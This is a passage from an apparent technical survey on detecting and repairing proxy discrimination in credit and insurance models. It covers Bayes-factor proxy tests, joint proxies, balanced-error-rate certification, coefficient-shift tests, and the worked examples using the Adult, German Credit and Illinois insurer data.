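This requires equally strong evidence for rare and common groups, but a flagged value identifies members of rare groups less reliably. For a group that makes up 3% of people, a value can reach the threshold even if 63% of those who have it belong to other groups. Someone who wants to know whether a value makes membership certain or nearly certain would still need a fixed threshold.

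### The comparison on synthetic data

Sharma compared the test with five other statistics on invented data. Each data set had 10,000 people, 20% of them in the group of interest, and one feature related to group membership in one of three ways. In the "smooth ramp", the group's share rises steadily with the feature. In the "local pocket", the group is concentrated in one tenth of the people, near the middle of the range. The "rare value" is a yes/no feature that is "yes" for only 1% of people. He varied the strength of the association, defined as the Bayes factor of the most revealing region. These are the averages at a strength of 100:

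| Statistic | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group share | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information | 0.315 | 0.147 | 0.014 |
| Cramér's V | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Correlation (absolute value) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Correlation and AUC barely detect the local pocket, though it contains about 48% of the group and only 0.5% of everyone else. People in the pocket have mid-range values, so the group's members don't rank consistently higher or lower than others.

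However, the comparison favours Sharma's statistic, because he defined strength by the most revealing region, and the statistic he found tracked strength best is based on that same region. Cramér's V also detects the pocket clearly, at 0.61. AUC failed partly because he calculated it from the raw values of numeric features. A model trained to recognise the pocket would reach an AUC of about 0.74. The KS test, which he did not include, would give a distance of about 0.26 for the pocket, easily significant with 10,000 people. But two bell curves a moderate distance apart would give the same figure, so the KS distance alone would not show how concentrated the group is.

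For the rare value, all five of the other statistics are low. That is reasonable given what they measure, because the feature gives almost no information about the 99% of people who don't have the value. Whether to worry about the rare value depends on whether the aim is to reduce the average gap between groups or to protect everyone from being singled out.

### Results on the Adult data

Sharma also applied the test to every value of each categorical feature in the Adult data, with B = 19. Some of his results are below. The implied B is the strength of the evidence a value provides, after a cautious allowance for sampling error.

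| Group (share of data) | Value | People with the value | Share in group | T | Implied B | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male (66.8%) | Husband | 19,716 | 100.0% | 0.975 | 2,502 | 0.58 |
| Male (66.8%) | Married, civilian spouse | 22,379 | 88.9% | 0.975 | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Female (33.2%) | Wife | 2,331 | 99.9% | 0.904 | 667 | 0.32 |
| Female (33.2%) | Private household service | 242 | 94.2% | 0.904 | 21 | 0.09 |
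| Asian-Pacific Islander (3.1%) | Born in the Philippines | 295 | 94.6% | 0.379 | 362 | 0.41 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander (3.1%) | Born in Japan | 92 | 57.6% | 0.379 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Other race (0.8%) | Born in the Dominican Republic | 103 | 20.4% | 0.137 | 20 | 0.10 |

All of these values except "married, civilian spouse" count as proxies, and "husband" is by far the clearest. The test also shows which sex a value indicates, whereas mutual information gives the same score for men and women.

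For native country, Sharma found that being born in the United States had higher mutual information with the Asian-Pacific Islander category (0.035) than being born in the Philippines (0.019), China (0.008) or India (0.007). He presents this as a failure of mutual information, because only 1% of people born in the United States belong to the category. But birth in the United States is evidence against membership, since about 22% of people born elsewhere are Asian-Pacific Islanders. Whether someone was born in the United States also distinguishes among everyone in the data, not just a few hundred people. His test is still better at finding which countries reveal someone's race.

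The results for marriage matter more for repair. The value "married, civilian spouse" belongs to about 61% of men and 15% of women, so a model that favours married people will favour far more men than women. Yet this value falls well short of the threshold. Private household service passes the threshold but covers only 0.5% of the data, so it can have little effect on the overall disparate impact ratio. Sharma designed his test to detect disparate treatment, in which a model uses a proxy for the protected attribute to make decisions. Anyone trying to bring the disparate impact ratio closer to 1 should also use a statistic that reflects how many people a difference affects, such as Cramér's V.

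His list of flagged values includes none from the six numeric features, although rank-based repair handles numeric features most naturally. Two groups had no flagged values. For white people, who make up 85.5% of the data, the threshold was 0.991, and no value came close to it. For American Indians, the threshold was only 0.156, but no value with enough records reached it.

### Choosing the regions and the strength of evidence

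For a numeric feature, the size of the regions can change the result. The highest share is π if one region contains everyone, and always 1 if each region contains one person. Between these extremes, smaller regions can reveal smaller clusters of group members but produce more false alarms. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people belong to the group and that the feature is unrelated to membership. With ten regions of 1,000 people, the highest share will be around 0.22. With 1,000 regions of ten people, it will often be 0.7 by chance.

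To allow for this, Sharma suggests replacing each region's observed share with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with 95% probability. The feature then counts as a proxy only if one of these bounds reaches T. For the Adult data, he also excluded values with fewer than 30 records, which removed Laos and Cambodia even though both had bounds above T.

Using the lower bound makes the test more demanding for rare values. With T = 0.826 and 100 people in a region, at least 89 must belong to the group before the lower bound reaches the threshold, which corresponds to B of about 32 rather than 19. In the synthetic data, features with a strength of exactly 19 scored below the threshold on average, with 0.81 for the smooth ramp, 0.78 for the local pocket and 0.74 for the rare value. Lower bounds would explain most of this shortfall. The pocket also scores lower because its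 edges don't line up exactly with the edges of the regions, which dilutes the group's share. Overlapping regions would reduce this dilution but greatly increase the number of tests. The 95% bound applies to each region separately, so a feature with many regions just below the threshold still has a higher chance of a false alarm.

The choice of B has an even larger effect. In data on Californian incomes, Sharma used B = 3 to test whether education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covers 11.7% of people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the lower bound for the group's share was 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28, so education counted as a proxy. With B = 19, which he used in his other experiments, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would not have counted as a proxy. In the Adult data, lowering B to 3 would make "married, civilian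 spouse" a proxy for being male.

Sharma leaves the choice of B to each organisation. He suggests calculating the implied B of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and using it as a benchmark. Organisations could also set two levels of B to sort features into low, medium and high risk. The benchmark makes a lender's decisions more consistent, but it can't show whether reviewers were right to accept those features. A lender could also choose B after seeing the results, so that its most valuable features pass. Fixing B and the region size before running the test would prevent this.

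He has a financial interest in the method. He works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the techniques, including a way to adjust flagged features instead of deleting them. He discloses this and acknowledges that the work takes a lender's perspective rather than a loan applicant's. His interest matters more for his advice on B than for the formula or the Adult results. The formula follows directly from Bayes' rule, and anyone can repeat the Adult results on public data, but lenders benefit from a standard that lets them set their own threshold.

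### Weakly associated features that still matter

A feature can pass every test in this section and still contribute to a gap between groups. Hurlin and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data without using gender, and its approval rates still differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.02). They then set one feature at a time to the same value for every applicant, without retraining the tree. Recording everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.52, while the tree's AUC for predicting repayment fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

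Telephone ownership is only weakly associated with gender in these data, so a screen based on Cramér's V would not have flagged it. The paper's explanation is that several features together can act as a proxy for gender, and that repairing one of them breaks the combination. The evidence is limited because the tree was trained and tested on the same 1,000 loans, and a p-value of 0.52 doesn't prove that the approval rates became equal.

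## Features that reveal the group in combination

A complex proxy is a set of features that reveals the protected attribute S only in combination, so a developer who tests each feature separately can miss it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that records changes of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. A change of name together with no joint account is better evidence of divorce than either fact alone, because people also change their names when they marry, and many people who never married have no joint account.

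Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

### Two features that pass every single-feature test

Suppose that groups S = 0 and S = 1 are the same size, and that two features each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In group S = 1 the features tend to rise together, with a correlation of +0.8. In group S = 0 one tends to be high when the other is low, with a correlation of −0.8.

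For each feature, the KS distance and the mutual information with S are 0, and the AUC is 0.5. No single-feature statistic can do better, however many people are in the data, because there is no difference to find. But the product of the two features is positive whenever both are above average or both are below it. In group S = 1 this happens with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π = 0.795

In group S = 0 the product is negative equally often, so guessing the group from the sign of the product is right 79.5% of the time. No other rule does better. Ranking people by the product gives an AUC of 0.90.

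A lender that adds the features instead of multiplying them can still treat the groups differently. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.90 in group S = 1 but only 0.63 in group S = 0, so extreme sums are much more common in group S = 1. If the lender approved everyone with a sum above 2, it would approve about 15% of group S = 1 and fewer than 0.1% of group S = 0.

Repairing each feature separately, as Feldman and colleagues do, would change nothing here, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. Johndrow and Lum (2017) explain in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that, in general, making each feature independent of S doesn't guarantee that predictions from all the features together will be independent of S. They acknowledge that separate repair worked well on the data sets where Feldman and colleagues tried it.

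Their own method adjusts the features in a chain. It repairs the first feature in the usual way, then repairs each later one by comparing people with members of their own group who have similar values for the features already adjusted. For example, suppose someone has a value of 1 for both features. In group S = 1, people with a first value of 1 average 0.8 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so this person is slightly above average and receives (1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33. In group S = 0, such people average −0.8 with the same standard deviation, so someone with the same values is far above average and receives (1 + 0.8)/0.6 = 3. After this step, the two features are uncorrelated in both groups, and their product no longer reveals anything about S.

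### Testing all the features together

An analyst can train a classifier to predict S from all the features at once, instead of testing combinations one by one. The analyst trains the classifier on part of the data and measures how well it identifies the group in the rest. Measuring this on the training data would exaggerate the result, because a flexible classifier can memorise individual people.

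The result can be an AUC or a balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. If Ŝ is the classifier's guess, then

BER = [P(Ŝ = 1 | S = 0) + P(Ŝ = 0 | S = 1)] / 2

A BER of 0 means perfect identification, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. In the Adult data, always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time but has a BER of 0.5.

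Whether a check finds this kind of pattern depends on the classifier. In the example above, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine would give both features a weight of about zero, because the groups have the same averages. A naive Bayes classifier would also miss the pattern, because it weighs the evidence from each feature separately. A model built from many decision trees can learn it. The check would fail here if it used the same class of model as the lender's decisions, as Weerts and colleagues advise, because the lender's score was linear. It is safer to try several classes of model and report the best result.

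Fagan proposes that courts should prefer the model with less "total proxy power" when two models are equally accurate. Measuring that total requires testing the features jointly, because adding up the associations of single features would give zero in this example.

If the classifier identifies the group, the analyst needs to know which features it relies on. The analyst can shuffle one column at a time in the held-out data and measure how far the AUC falls. In the example, shuffling either column reduces the AUC from 0.90 to 0.5, so the classifier relies on both features. The analyst can also retrain the classifier, leaving out one feature at a time. If two columns contain nearly the same information, removing either one alone makes little difference, so the analyst should also try removing correlated features together.

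### From balanced error rate to disparate impact

Feldman and colleagues connect the BER to the disparate impact ratio by treating a lender's decisions as guesses about S. Approved applicants are guessed to be in the advantaged group and rejected applicants in the disadvantaged group. If the lender approves 30% of women and 60% of men, the guess is wrong for 30% of women and 40% of men, so its BER is 0.35.

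In general, let β be the approval rate of the disadvantaged group. If the disparate impact ratio is 0.8 or less, the other group's approval rate is at least 1.25β, and the BER of this guess is at most

(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

With β = 0.3, the limit is 0.4625. Any decision rule with this β and a ratio of 0.8 or less can be used to guess the group with a BER at or below the limit. So if even the best possible classifier has a BER above the limit, no decision rule with this β can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues use this to certify a data set without seeing the lender's model.

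del Barrio and colleagues extended the result to any ratio τ, for which the limit is 1/2 − (β/2)(1/τ − 1). They also showed that the lowest possible BER is (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups' joint distributions. In the example with opposite correlations, d is 0.59 and the lowest BER is 0.205, far below any limit that would allow certification.

The certificate is hard to obtain. With β = 0.3, a single bell-shaped feature can prevent it if the group means differ by 0.19 standard deviations. The limit also moves towards 0.5 as β falls, to 0.4875 at β = 0.1 and 0.499 at β = 0.01, so a certificate calculated for one approval rate doesn't cover a lender with a lower rate. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could deliberately lower β, making discrimination harder to detect, by interviewing many applicants from the disadvantaged group whom it doesn't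 intend to hire.

Feldman and colleagues tried the method on original and repaired versions of three data sets: German Credit with age as the protected attribute, Adult with gender, and the results of a promotion exam taken by 118 firefighters. No version with a BER above the limit had a ratio much below 0.8. They suspect that the few errors, which were very close to the limit, came from estimating β.

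These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the certificate is valid only if the classifier achieves the lowest possible BER. The experiments used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes, all of which would have certified the example with opposite correlations. The experiments also left out unordered categorical features, including the relationship column, which is the strongest single proxy for sex in the Adult data.

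### Repairing one of two correlated features

Developers also need to test features jointly after choosing which ones to repair. Suppose men's income and spending are each one standard deviation higher than women's on average, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The groups are the same size, and all the distributions are bell-shaped.

For data like these, the Mahalanobis distance D measures how far apart the groups are once we allow for the correlation between features. With standard deviations of 1, gaps of d₁ and d₂ between the group means, and a correlation of ρ within groups,

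D² = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The best score for guessing the group is a weighted sum of the features, and D is the gap between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If we draw one person from each group, the difference between their scores has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √2 in the same units. The AUC is therefore Φ(D/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The lowest BER is Φ(−D/2).

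Before repair, both gaps are 1 and D² = 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.11. Repairing spending reduces its gap to 0 but leaves the correlation within each group unchanged, so D² rises to 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. Repairing both features reduces D to 0.

| Features repaired | D | AUC for S | Lowest BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Spending only | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

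Repairing only spending makes the group easier to identify. Repaired spending still predicts income within each group, with a residual standard deviation of 0.6, but no longer reflects the difference between the groups. Men therefore have incomes one unit higher on average than women with the same repaired spending. Subtracting the income predicted from spending keeps this gap at one unit but reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.6, so the gap grows from 1 to 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations. Deleting the spending column instead would leave an AUC of 0.76 for identifying the group.

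The effect depends on the correlation:

| Correlation within groups | AUC, neither repaired | AUC, one repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

When the two gaps are equal, repairing one feature is counterproductive if the correlation is above 0.5. Repairing both brings the AUC to 0.5 in every row, but only because the correlation is the same in both groups. If it differed, the features could still reveal the group, as in the first example.

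A model can become fairer even when the AUC for S rises. Suppose a lender adds income and spending and approves everyone whose total is above the midpoint between the group averages. Repairing spending alone would raise its disparate impact ratio from 0.43 to 0.66. But a model that gives spending a negative weight could use the contrast between the two features, and if it approved everyone it classed as a man, the ratio would be 0.25. People who repair data without knowing which model will use it can't tell whether the repair will make decisions more or less fair.

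A simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) shows that deleting one feature can also increase the disparity between groups. Two features take the values −1 and 1, and a favourable outcome is likely when they match. They match for 75% of one group and 80% of the other, so the groups have similar outcomes, but each feature on its own is distributed very differently in the two groups. When Wang and colleagues deleted one of the features and retrained a logistic regression, their measure of the difference between the groups' predicted outcomes rose from 14.0% to 24.8%. The model could no longer use the match between the two features, so it relied on the remaining one, whose distribution differs sharply between the groups.

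Before settling on a set of features to repair, developers should repair that set in a copy of the data and rerun the joint test. If the AUC rises, they should first examine the unrepaired features that correlate strongly with the repaired ones.

### When strong proxies lead to unfair predictions

Ceccon and colleagues studied how much joint proxies contribute to unfairness. They used five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images, with marital status as a second protected attribute in the Adult data, for a total of eight cases. To imitate biased records, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unaltered.

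They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model correctly identifies. These are averages over ten runs, using logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images:

| Data (protected attribute) | AUC for S | Gap, no outcomes changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
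| Chest X-rays (gender) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime rates (ethnicity) | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult (gender) | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions (skin type) | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit (age) | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending (ethnicity) | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment (ethnicity) | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

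In the four cases with an AUC above 0.9, changing all the favourable outcomes widened the gap by between 0.27 and 0.47. In the other four, it widened the gap by at most 0.19, and the change was not statistically significant for reoffending and employment. A model can learn to give one group lower predictions only if it can distinguish that group from the other using the features. When the proxies are weak, the altered records lower the model's predictions for both groups.

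Strong proxies need not produce a gap by themselves. In the chest X-ray data, a model can predict gender almost perfectly from the images, yet the gap was only 0.01 before any outcomes were changed. On average across the diseases, 41% of men and 40% of women in those data have the condition being predicted. In the Adult data, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people earn more than $50,000, and the gap was 0.36 before any outcomes were changed. A high AUC for predicting S is therefore most worrying when the recorded outcomes differ between groups, especially if there is reason to think the records are biased.

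When Ceccon and colleagues weakened the proxies by removing features, changing outcomes affected the gap less, particularly in the Adult data. In a separate test with the original outcomes, removing only the feature most correlated with S greatly reduced unfairness by marital status in the Adult data but made almost no difference in the employment data, where the proxies were already weak.

Having too few members of the disadvantaged group in the training data mattered much less. Removing all of them significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases, the chest X-rays and gender in the Adult data.

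Ceccon and colleagues propose summarising a data set in a "Data Bias Profile" with three measures: the difference in the groups' shares of the data, the AUC for S, and how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. For tabular data, the reported AUCs come from logistic regression, so they may understate proxies that depend on combinations of features like the one in the first example. Developers can use the profile to compare data sets, or the same data before and after repair. They set no cut-offs, so developers have to decide how high an AUC for S they will accept.

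## Testing whether a feature predicts through group membership

The statistics in the last two sections measure how well features reveal the protected attribute S. They don't use the outcome Y, so they can't show whether a feature is useful to a model only because it reveals S. To find out, an analyst has to check whether the feature still predicts Y among people of the same group. This test applies the predictiveness definition of a proxy.

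### The coefficient-shift test

The usual method compares two regressions. The first predicts Y from the feature, and the second adds S. If the feature's coefficient changes, part of its apparent effect in the first regression came from its link with S.

Suppose a lender predicts how much borrowers repay, in thousands of dollars, from whether they rent (X = 0) or own their home (X = 1). Owners repay 2 more than renters in the same group, and members of the advantaged group repay 3 more than other people with the same housing:

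Y = 2X + 3S

The lender has records of 100 renters and 100 owners:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 55 people repay 0 | 45 people repay 3 | 1.35 |
| Owners | 45 people repay 2 | 55 people repay 5 | 3.65 |

An analyst who ignores S finds that owners repay 2.3 more than renters. Housing itself accounts for 2 of this, and the other 0.3 arises because owners are more often in the advantaged group.

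The general formula starts from Y = βX + γS + e, where e is an error unrelated to X and S. A regression of Y on X alone gives the coefficient

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β + γ · Cov(X, S) / Var(X) = β + γδ

where δ is the slope from regressing S on X. In the example, δ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so the coefficient is 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. Adding S to the regression removes it, and the coefficient falls to 2, a shift of 13%. If the regression also includes other features, the formula still holds, but δ becomes the coefficient of X in a regression of S on X and those features.

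For a pure proxy, the shift removes the whole coefficient. In the earlier car insurance example, part-time workers' claim rate is 4.2 percentage points lower than full-time workers'. Women make up 75% of part-time workers and 33% of full-time workers, so δ is 0.417. Women's claim rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's, and multiplying this difference by δ gives the entire 4.2 points.

The coefficient doesn't shift if either γ or δ is 0. A feature can therefore predict S well and still pass the test if S makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same value of the feature. The test can also miss complex proxies. In the earlier example of two features with opposite correlations in the two groups, δ is 0 for each feature, so neither coefficient shifts. The analyst would have to add the product of the features as a separate column to detect the proxy.

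Adding S to the regression also assumes that the feature has the same effect in each group. If job tenure predicts repayment strongly among men and not at all among women, the regression gives a single coefficient between the two effects. Fitting a separate regression for each group would show the difference.

Full repair changes the result of the test by giving X the same distribution in both groups. If X is the only feature, δ is then 0, and X's coefficient is the same with or without S. This may not hold if developers repair only some of several correlated features. In the earlier income and spending example, women have higher repaired spending than men with the same income, so the coefficient on spending can still change when S is added.

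### Predicting with the within-group coefficients

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) uses the second regression to make predictions. In Hurlin and colleagues' summary of the method, the developer first fits a model that includes S, so that the other features' coefficients don't absorb its effect. The developer then applies those coefficients to each person's other features to predict the outcome, replacing the effect of S with the same constant for everyone.

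In the housing example, the average value of S is 0.5, so that constant is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The results compare with two simpler approaches as follows:

| Approach | Prediction for renters | Prediction for owners | Gap between the groups' average predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use housing and ignore S | 1.35 | 3.65 | 0.23 | 2.23 |
| Fit with S, then use the same constant for everyone | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
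| Delete housing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.55 |

Removing the proxy effect barely reduces accuracy here, while deleting the feature reduces it a great deal. Pope and Sydnor similarly report that their method can eliminate proxy effects while preserving accuracy better than a ban on contentious features. They used data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed workers are likely to exhaust their benefits and directs those workers to job-search help.

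The remaining gap of 0.20 reflects the difference in home ownership, which is 55% in the advantaged group and 45% in the other. The method leaves this gap in place, whereas repairing the housing feature would remove it. The method also requires control over the model, so someone who can change only the data cannot use it.

Prince and Schwarcz explain why deleting proxies one at a time may not work. If S itself affects the outcome, a model that loses one proxy will use another. For example, an insurer's model without access to genetic test results could use membership of a social media page about genetic conditions instead. If the model is fitted with S included, such features no longer improve its predictions by standing in for S. Prince and Schwarcz propose requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of features other than S.

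Yang and Dobbie (2020) proposed a similar approach for predicting defendants' behaviour before trial. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, they include race when estimating the model but omit each defendant's race when making decisions. They found that this could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly detained.

However, using the within-group coefficients can widen a gap. Suppose women and men repay equally well, but women's recorded incomes are one unit lower than those of equally reliable men. Among people with the same income, women repay more. If the groups are the same size and the variance of income within each is 0.75, the income coefficient rises from 0.75 to 1 when the analyst adds sex. Using the higher coefficient increases the gap between men's and women's average predictions from 0.75 to 1, even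 though their actual repayments don't differ. The direction of the shift in the coefficient therefore matters as well as its size.

Kumar and colleagues quote a stricter criterion from Bartlett and colleagues that would catch this case. It removes the part of a feature explained by creditworthiness and checks whether the remainder still correlates with race or ethnicity. If we apply it to sex in this example, the remainder is the unit by which women's incomes understate their reliability. A lender using the criterion would reject unadjusted income, even though it predicts repayment within each group.

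### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

The US Federal Reserve ran a large early test of within-group prediction for its 2007 report to Congress. The data needed for such a test are rare because US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race unless the loan is a mortgage. Kumar and colleagues explain that the Federal Reserve was the first to combine a nationally representative sample of credit records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration.

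Avery and colleagues reasoned that a characteristic that was purely a proxy would stop predicting repayment in a "demographically neutral environment". They considered creating one by controlling for demographic group in the regression or by fitting the regression to a single group. They concluded that credit scores had a "differential effect" across groups but didn't produce a disparate impact, because credit characteristics did not act as proxies for race or ethnicity.

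This conclusion depends on the strict definition, under which a characteristic that gets only half its predictive value from race is not a proxy. An analyst should report the size of the shift as well as whether the characteristic remains predictive, because the size would reveal such a partial proxy.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise the study for focusing on linear models and individual variables. They cite Gillis, who found that the variables in US mortgage data together predict race better than zip code does.

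### Colorado's draft test

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a coefficient-shift test that Colorado's insurance division included in a 2023 draft regulation on life insurance. The insurer fits one regression using traditional underwriting factors and non-traditional variables, then fits another that also includes race and ethnicity. If a non-traditional variable's coefficient changes, this counts as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The draft recommends logistic regression for approvals and linear regression for premiums per $1,000 of cover. Insurers without records of race infer it from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

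The Federal Trade Commission had already compared coefficients this way in 2007 to investigate whether insurance scores based on credit records stood in for race and neighbourhood income when predicting car insurance claims.

A test that treats any shift as evidence is too broad, because almost every coefficient moves slightly when the analyst adds another variable. Other parts of Colorado's draft set limits for the effect of race itself, at 5 percentage points for approval rates and 5% of the average premium. The coefficient-shift test needs a similar limit and a reliable way to judge whether a shift could be due to chance.

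### Why the usual standard errors fail for prices

Huang and Hooker argue that auditors of pricing algorithms often get the standard error, which describes how much an estimate would vary by chance, wrong. The classical formula for it in a regression assumes that outcomes contain random noise, so two borrowers with identical records may repay different amounts. But a typical pricing algorithm always gives the same quote for the same profile.

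Prices still don't lie exactly on the regression line, because the line is only a simplified version of the algorithm. The features determine the errors. If an insurer adds surcharges in certain territories, many with large minority populations, a regression that leaves out territory will have larger errors there. The classical formula for standard errors assumes that the typical error is the same size everywhere, so the standard errors it gives may be too large or too small.

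Some uncertainty remains even without noise, because a different sample of profiles or places would give a different fitted line. Huang and Hooker estimate this uncertainty with a "sandwich" formula, which uses the size of the error at each observation. They applied it to regressions measuring how much more each of 34 Illinois car insurers charged in minority zip codes. The sandwich standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the classical ones.

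For a coefficient shift, there is a second and much larger problem. If b₁ is the coefficient without S and b₂ the coefficient with it, then

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂)

Both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates rise and fall together. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats them as independent and leaves out the last term. In the Illinois data, including the term reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. If the two estimates have equal variances, this reduction implies a correlation of about 0.993 between them.

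Leaving out the covariance would also be a mistake for random outcomes such as loan repayments, because both regressions would still use the same people. The comparison between the formulas therefore shows the effect of that mistake more than anything specific to prices.

### The Illinois car insurers

The Illinois data, from the news organisation ProPublica, cover 923 zip codes. All the quotes were for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. Huang and Hooker classed a zip code as minority if at least half its residents were non-white, and 104 met this definition. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in minority zip codes than elsewhere ($482 compared with $356), although the state's measure of insurance losses per vehicle was only 11.6% higher there.

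They tested whether this risk measure acted as a proxy for the minority classification. For each insurer, they compared the risk coefficient with and without the classification. They counted a shift as proxy discrimination only if it was both statistically significant and larger than 10% of the original coefficient. These are some of their results, where z is the shift divided by its standard error and must exceed 1.645 to be significant:

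| Insurer | Shift | z, usual formula | z, corrected formula | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Geico Indemnity | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | 9.3% | 0.96 | 11.59 | No |
| Garrison | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

None of the 34 insurers had a significant shift under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one, and 16 of the shifts exceeded 10%.

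The number 16 depends heavily on the threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgement. A threshold of 5% would have included all 34 insurers, while a threshold of 12% would have included only six. Huang and Hooker advise auditors to choose the threshold before looking at the data. Even for Farmers Automobile, 78% of the risk coefficient remained after they added the minority classification, so the risk measure was at most a partial proxy.

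The meaning of the shifts is also uncertain. Y is the insurer's price, not the customer's later claims, so the test can't show whether the risk measure predicts losses through race. The minority coefficient may also reflect parts of the pricing formula missing from the regression, such as territory charges. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that legitimate factors they couldn't observe may explain some of the difference in prices. The risk measure was an average for 2012 to 2014, while the prices were from 2017. It also did not describe each insurer's own losses.

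The data describe zip codes, not individual customers, so they can't show whether an insurer would charge a Black driver and a white driver on the same street different prices. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

### Tracing a model's gap to individual features

Decision trees and many other complex models don't have a single coefficient for each feature, so the coefficient-shift test doesn't apply to them directly. An analyst could instead train two versions of such a model, both with S but only one with the feature. If the version with the feature is more accurate on new data, the feature contains some information about the outcome beyond S.

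Hurlin and colleagues instead look for the features responsible for a gap in a finished model's decisions. They use a fairness partial dependence plot, which shows the result of a fairness test when every applicant is given the same value of a feature, for each possible value. For age, the analyst sets every applicant's age to 25, then to 26, and so on, and repeats the test each time. Their earlier telephone experiment is one point on such a plot. If the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant for at least one value, the feature is a "candidate variable".

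In the German Credit decision tree described earlier, six of the 14 features were candidate variables: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and telephone. The first five had significant associations with default, gender or both, while telephone had little link with either. Replacing equal approval rates with three other definitions of fairness, two of which also take account of who repaid, produced the same six features.

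Giving everyone the same value for a feature often worked better than deleting the feature and retraining the tree. Deleting credit history, loan purpose or savings still left a significant gap in approval rates, probably because the new tree used correlated features instead. Deleting account status left no significant gap, but it reduced the tree's AUC for predicting repayment from 0.839 to 0.673, a far larger fall than in the telephone experiment.

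Hurlin and colleagues tried the method on people whose records the models had not seen. They trained the models on 17,408 credit card customers in Taiwan and tested them on another 8,575. One model, built from many decision trees, approved men and women at significantly different rates (p = 0.02). Setting one of four candidate variables, the amount of a previous payment, to the same value for everyone removed the significant difference and reduced the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767.

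A candidate variable need not be a proxy, because setting an important feature to a single value can make decisions more uniform even if the feature is unrelated to gender. In the German data, one value of account status led the tree to approve everyone, which made approval rates equal for men and women. Numeric features are also more likely to become candidates, because each extra value is another chance for the p-value to rise above 0.05.

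The results also depend on the model. Hurlin and colleagues trained another decision tree on the same data with slightly different settings and found no significant gap to explain. Someone repairing data for an unknown model could therefore make these plots for several trial models and look for features that recur.

### Within-group prediction and past discrimination

A feature can predict the outcome within every group and still reflect past discrimination. In the housing example, suppose the advantaged group owns more homes because banks used to refuse mortgages to everyone else. Owners still repay 2 more than renters in the same group, and the coefficient still shifts from 2.3 to 2. The test would give the same result if the groups had different preferences about housing. It separates the effect of housing from that of group membership, but it can't show why the groups' housing differs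 or whether a lender may legitimately use that difference.

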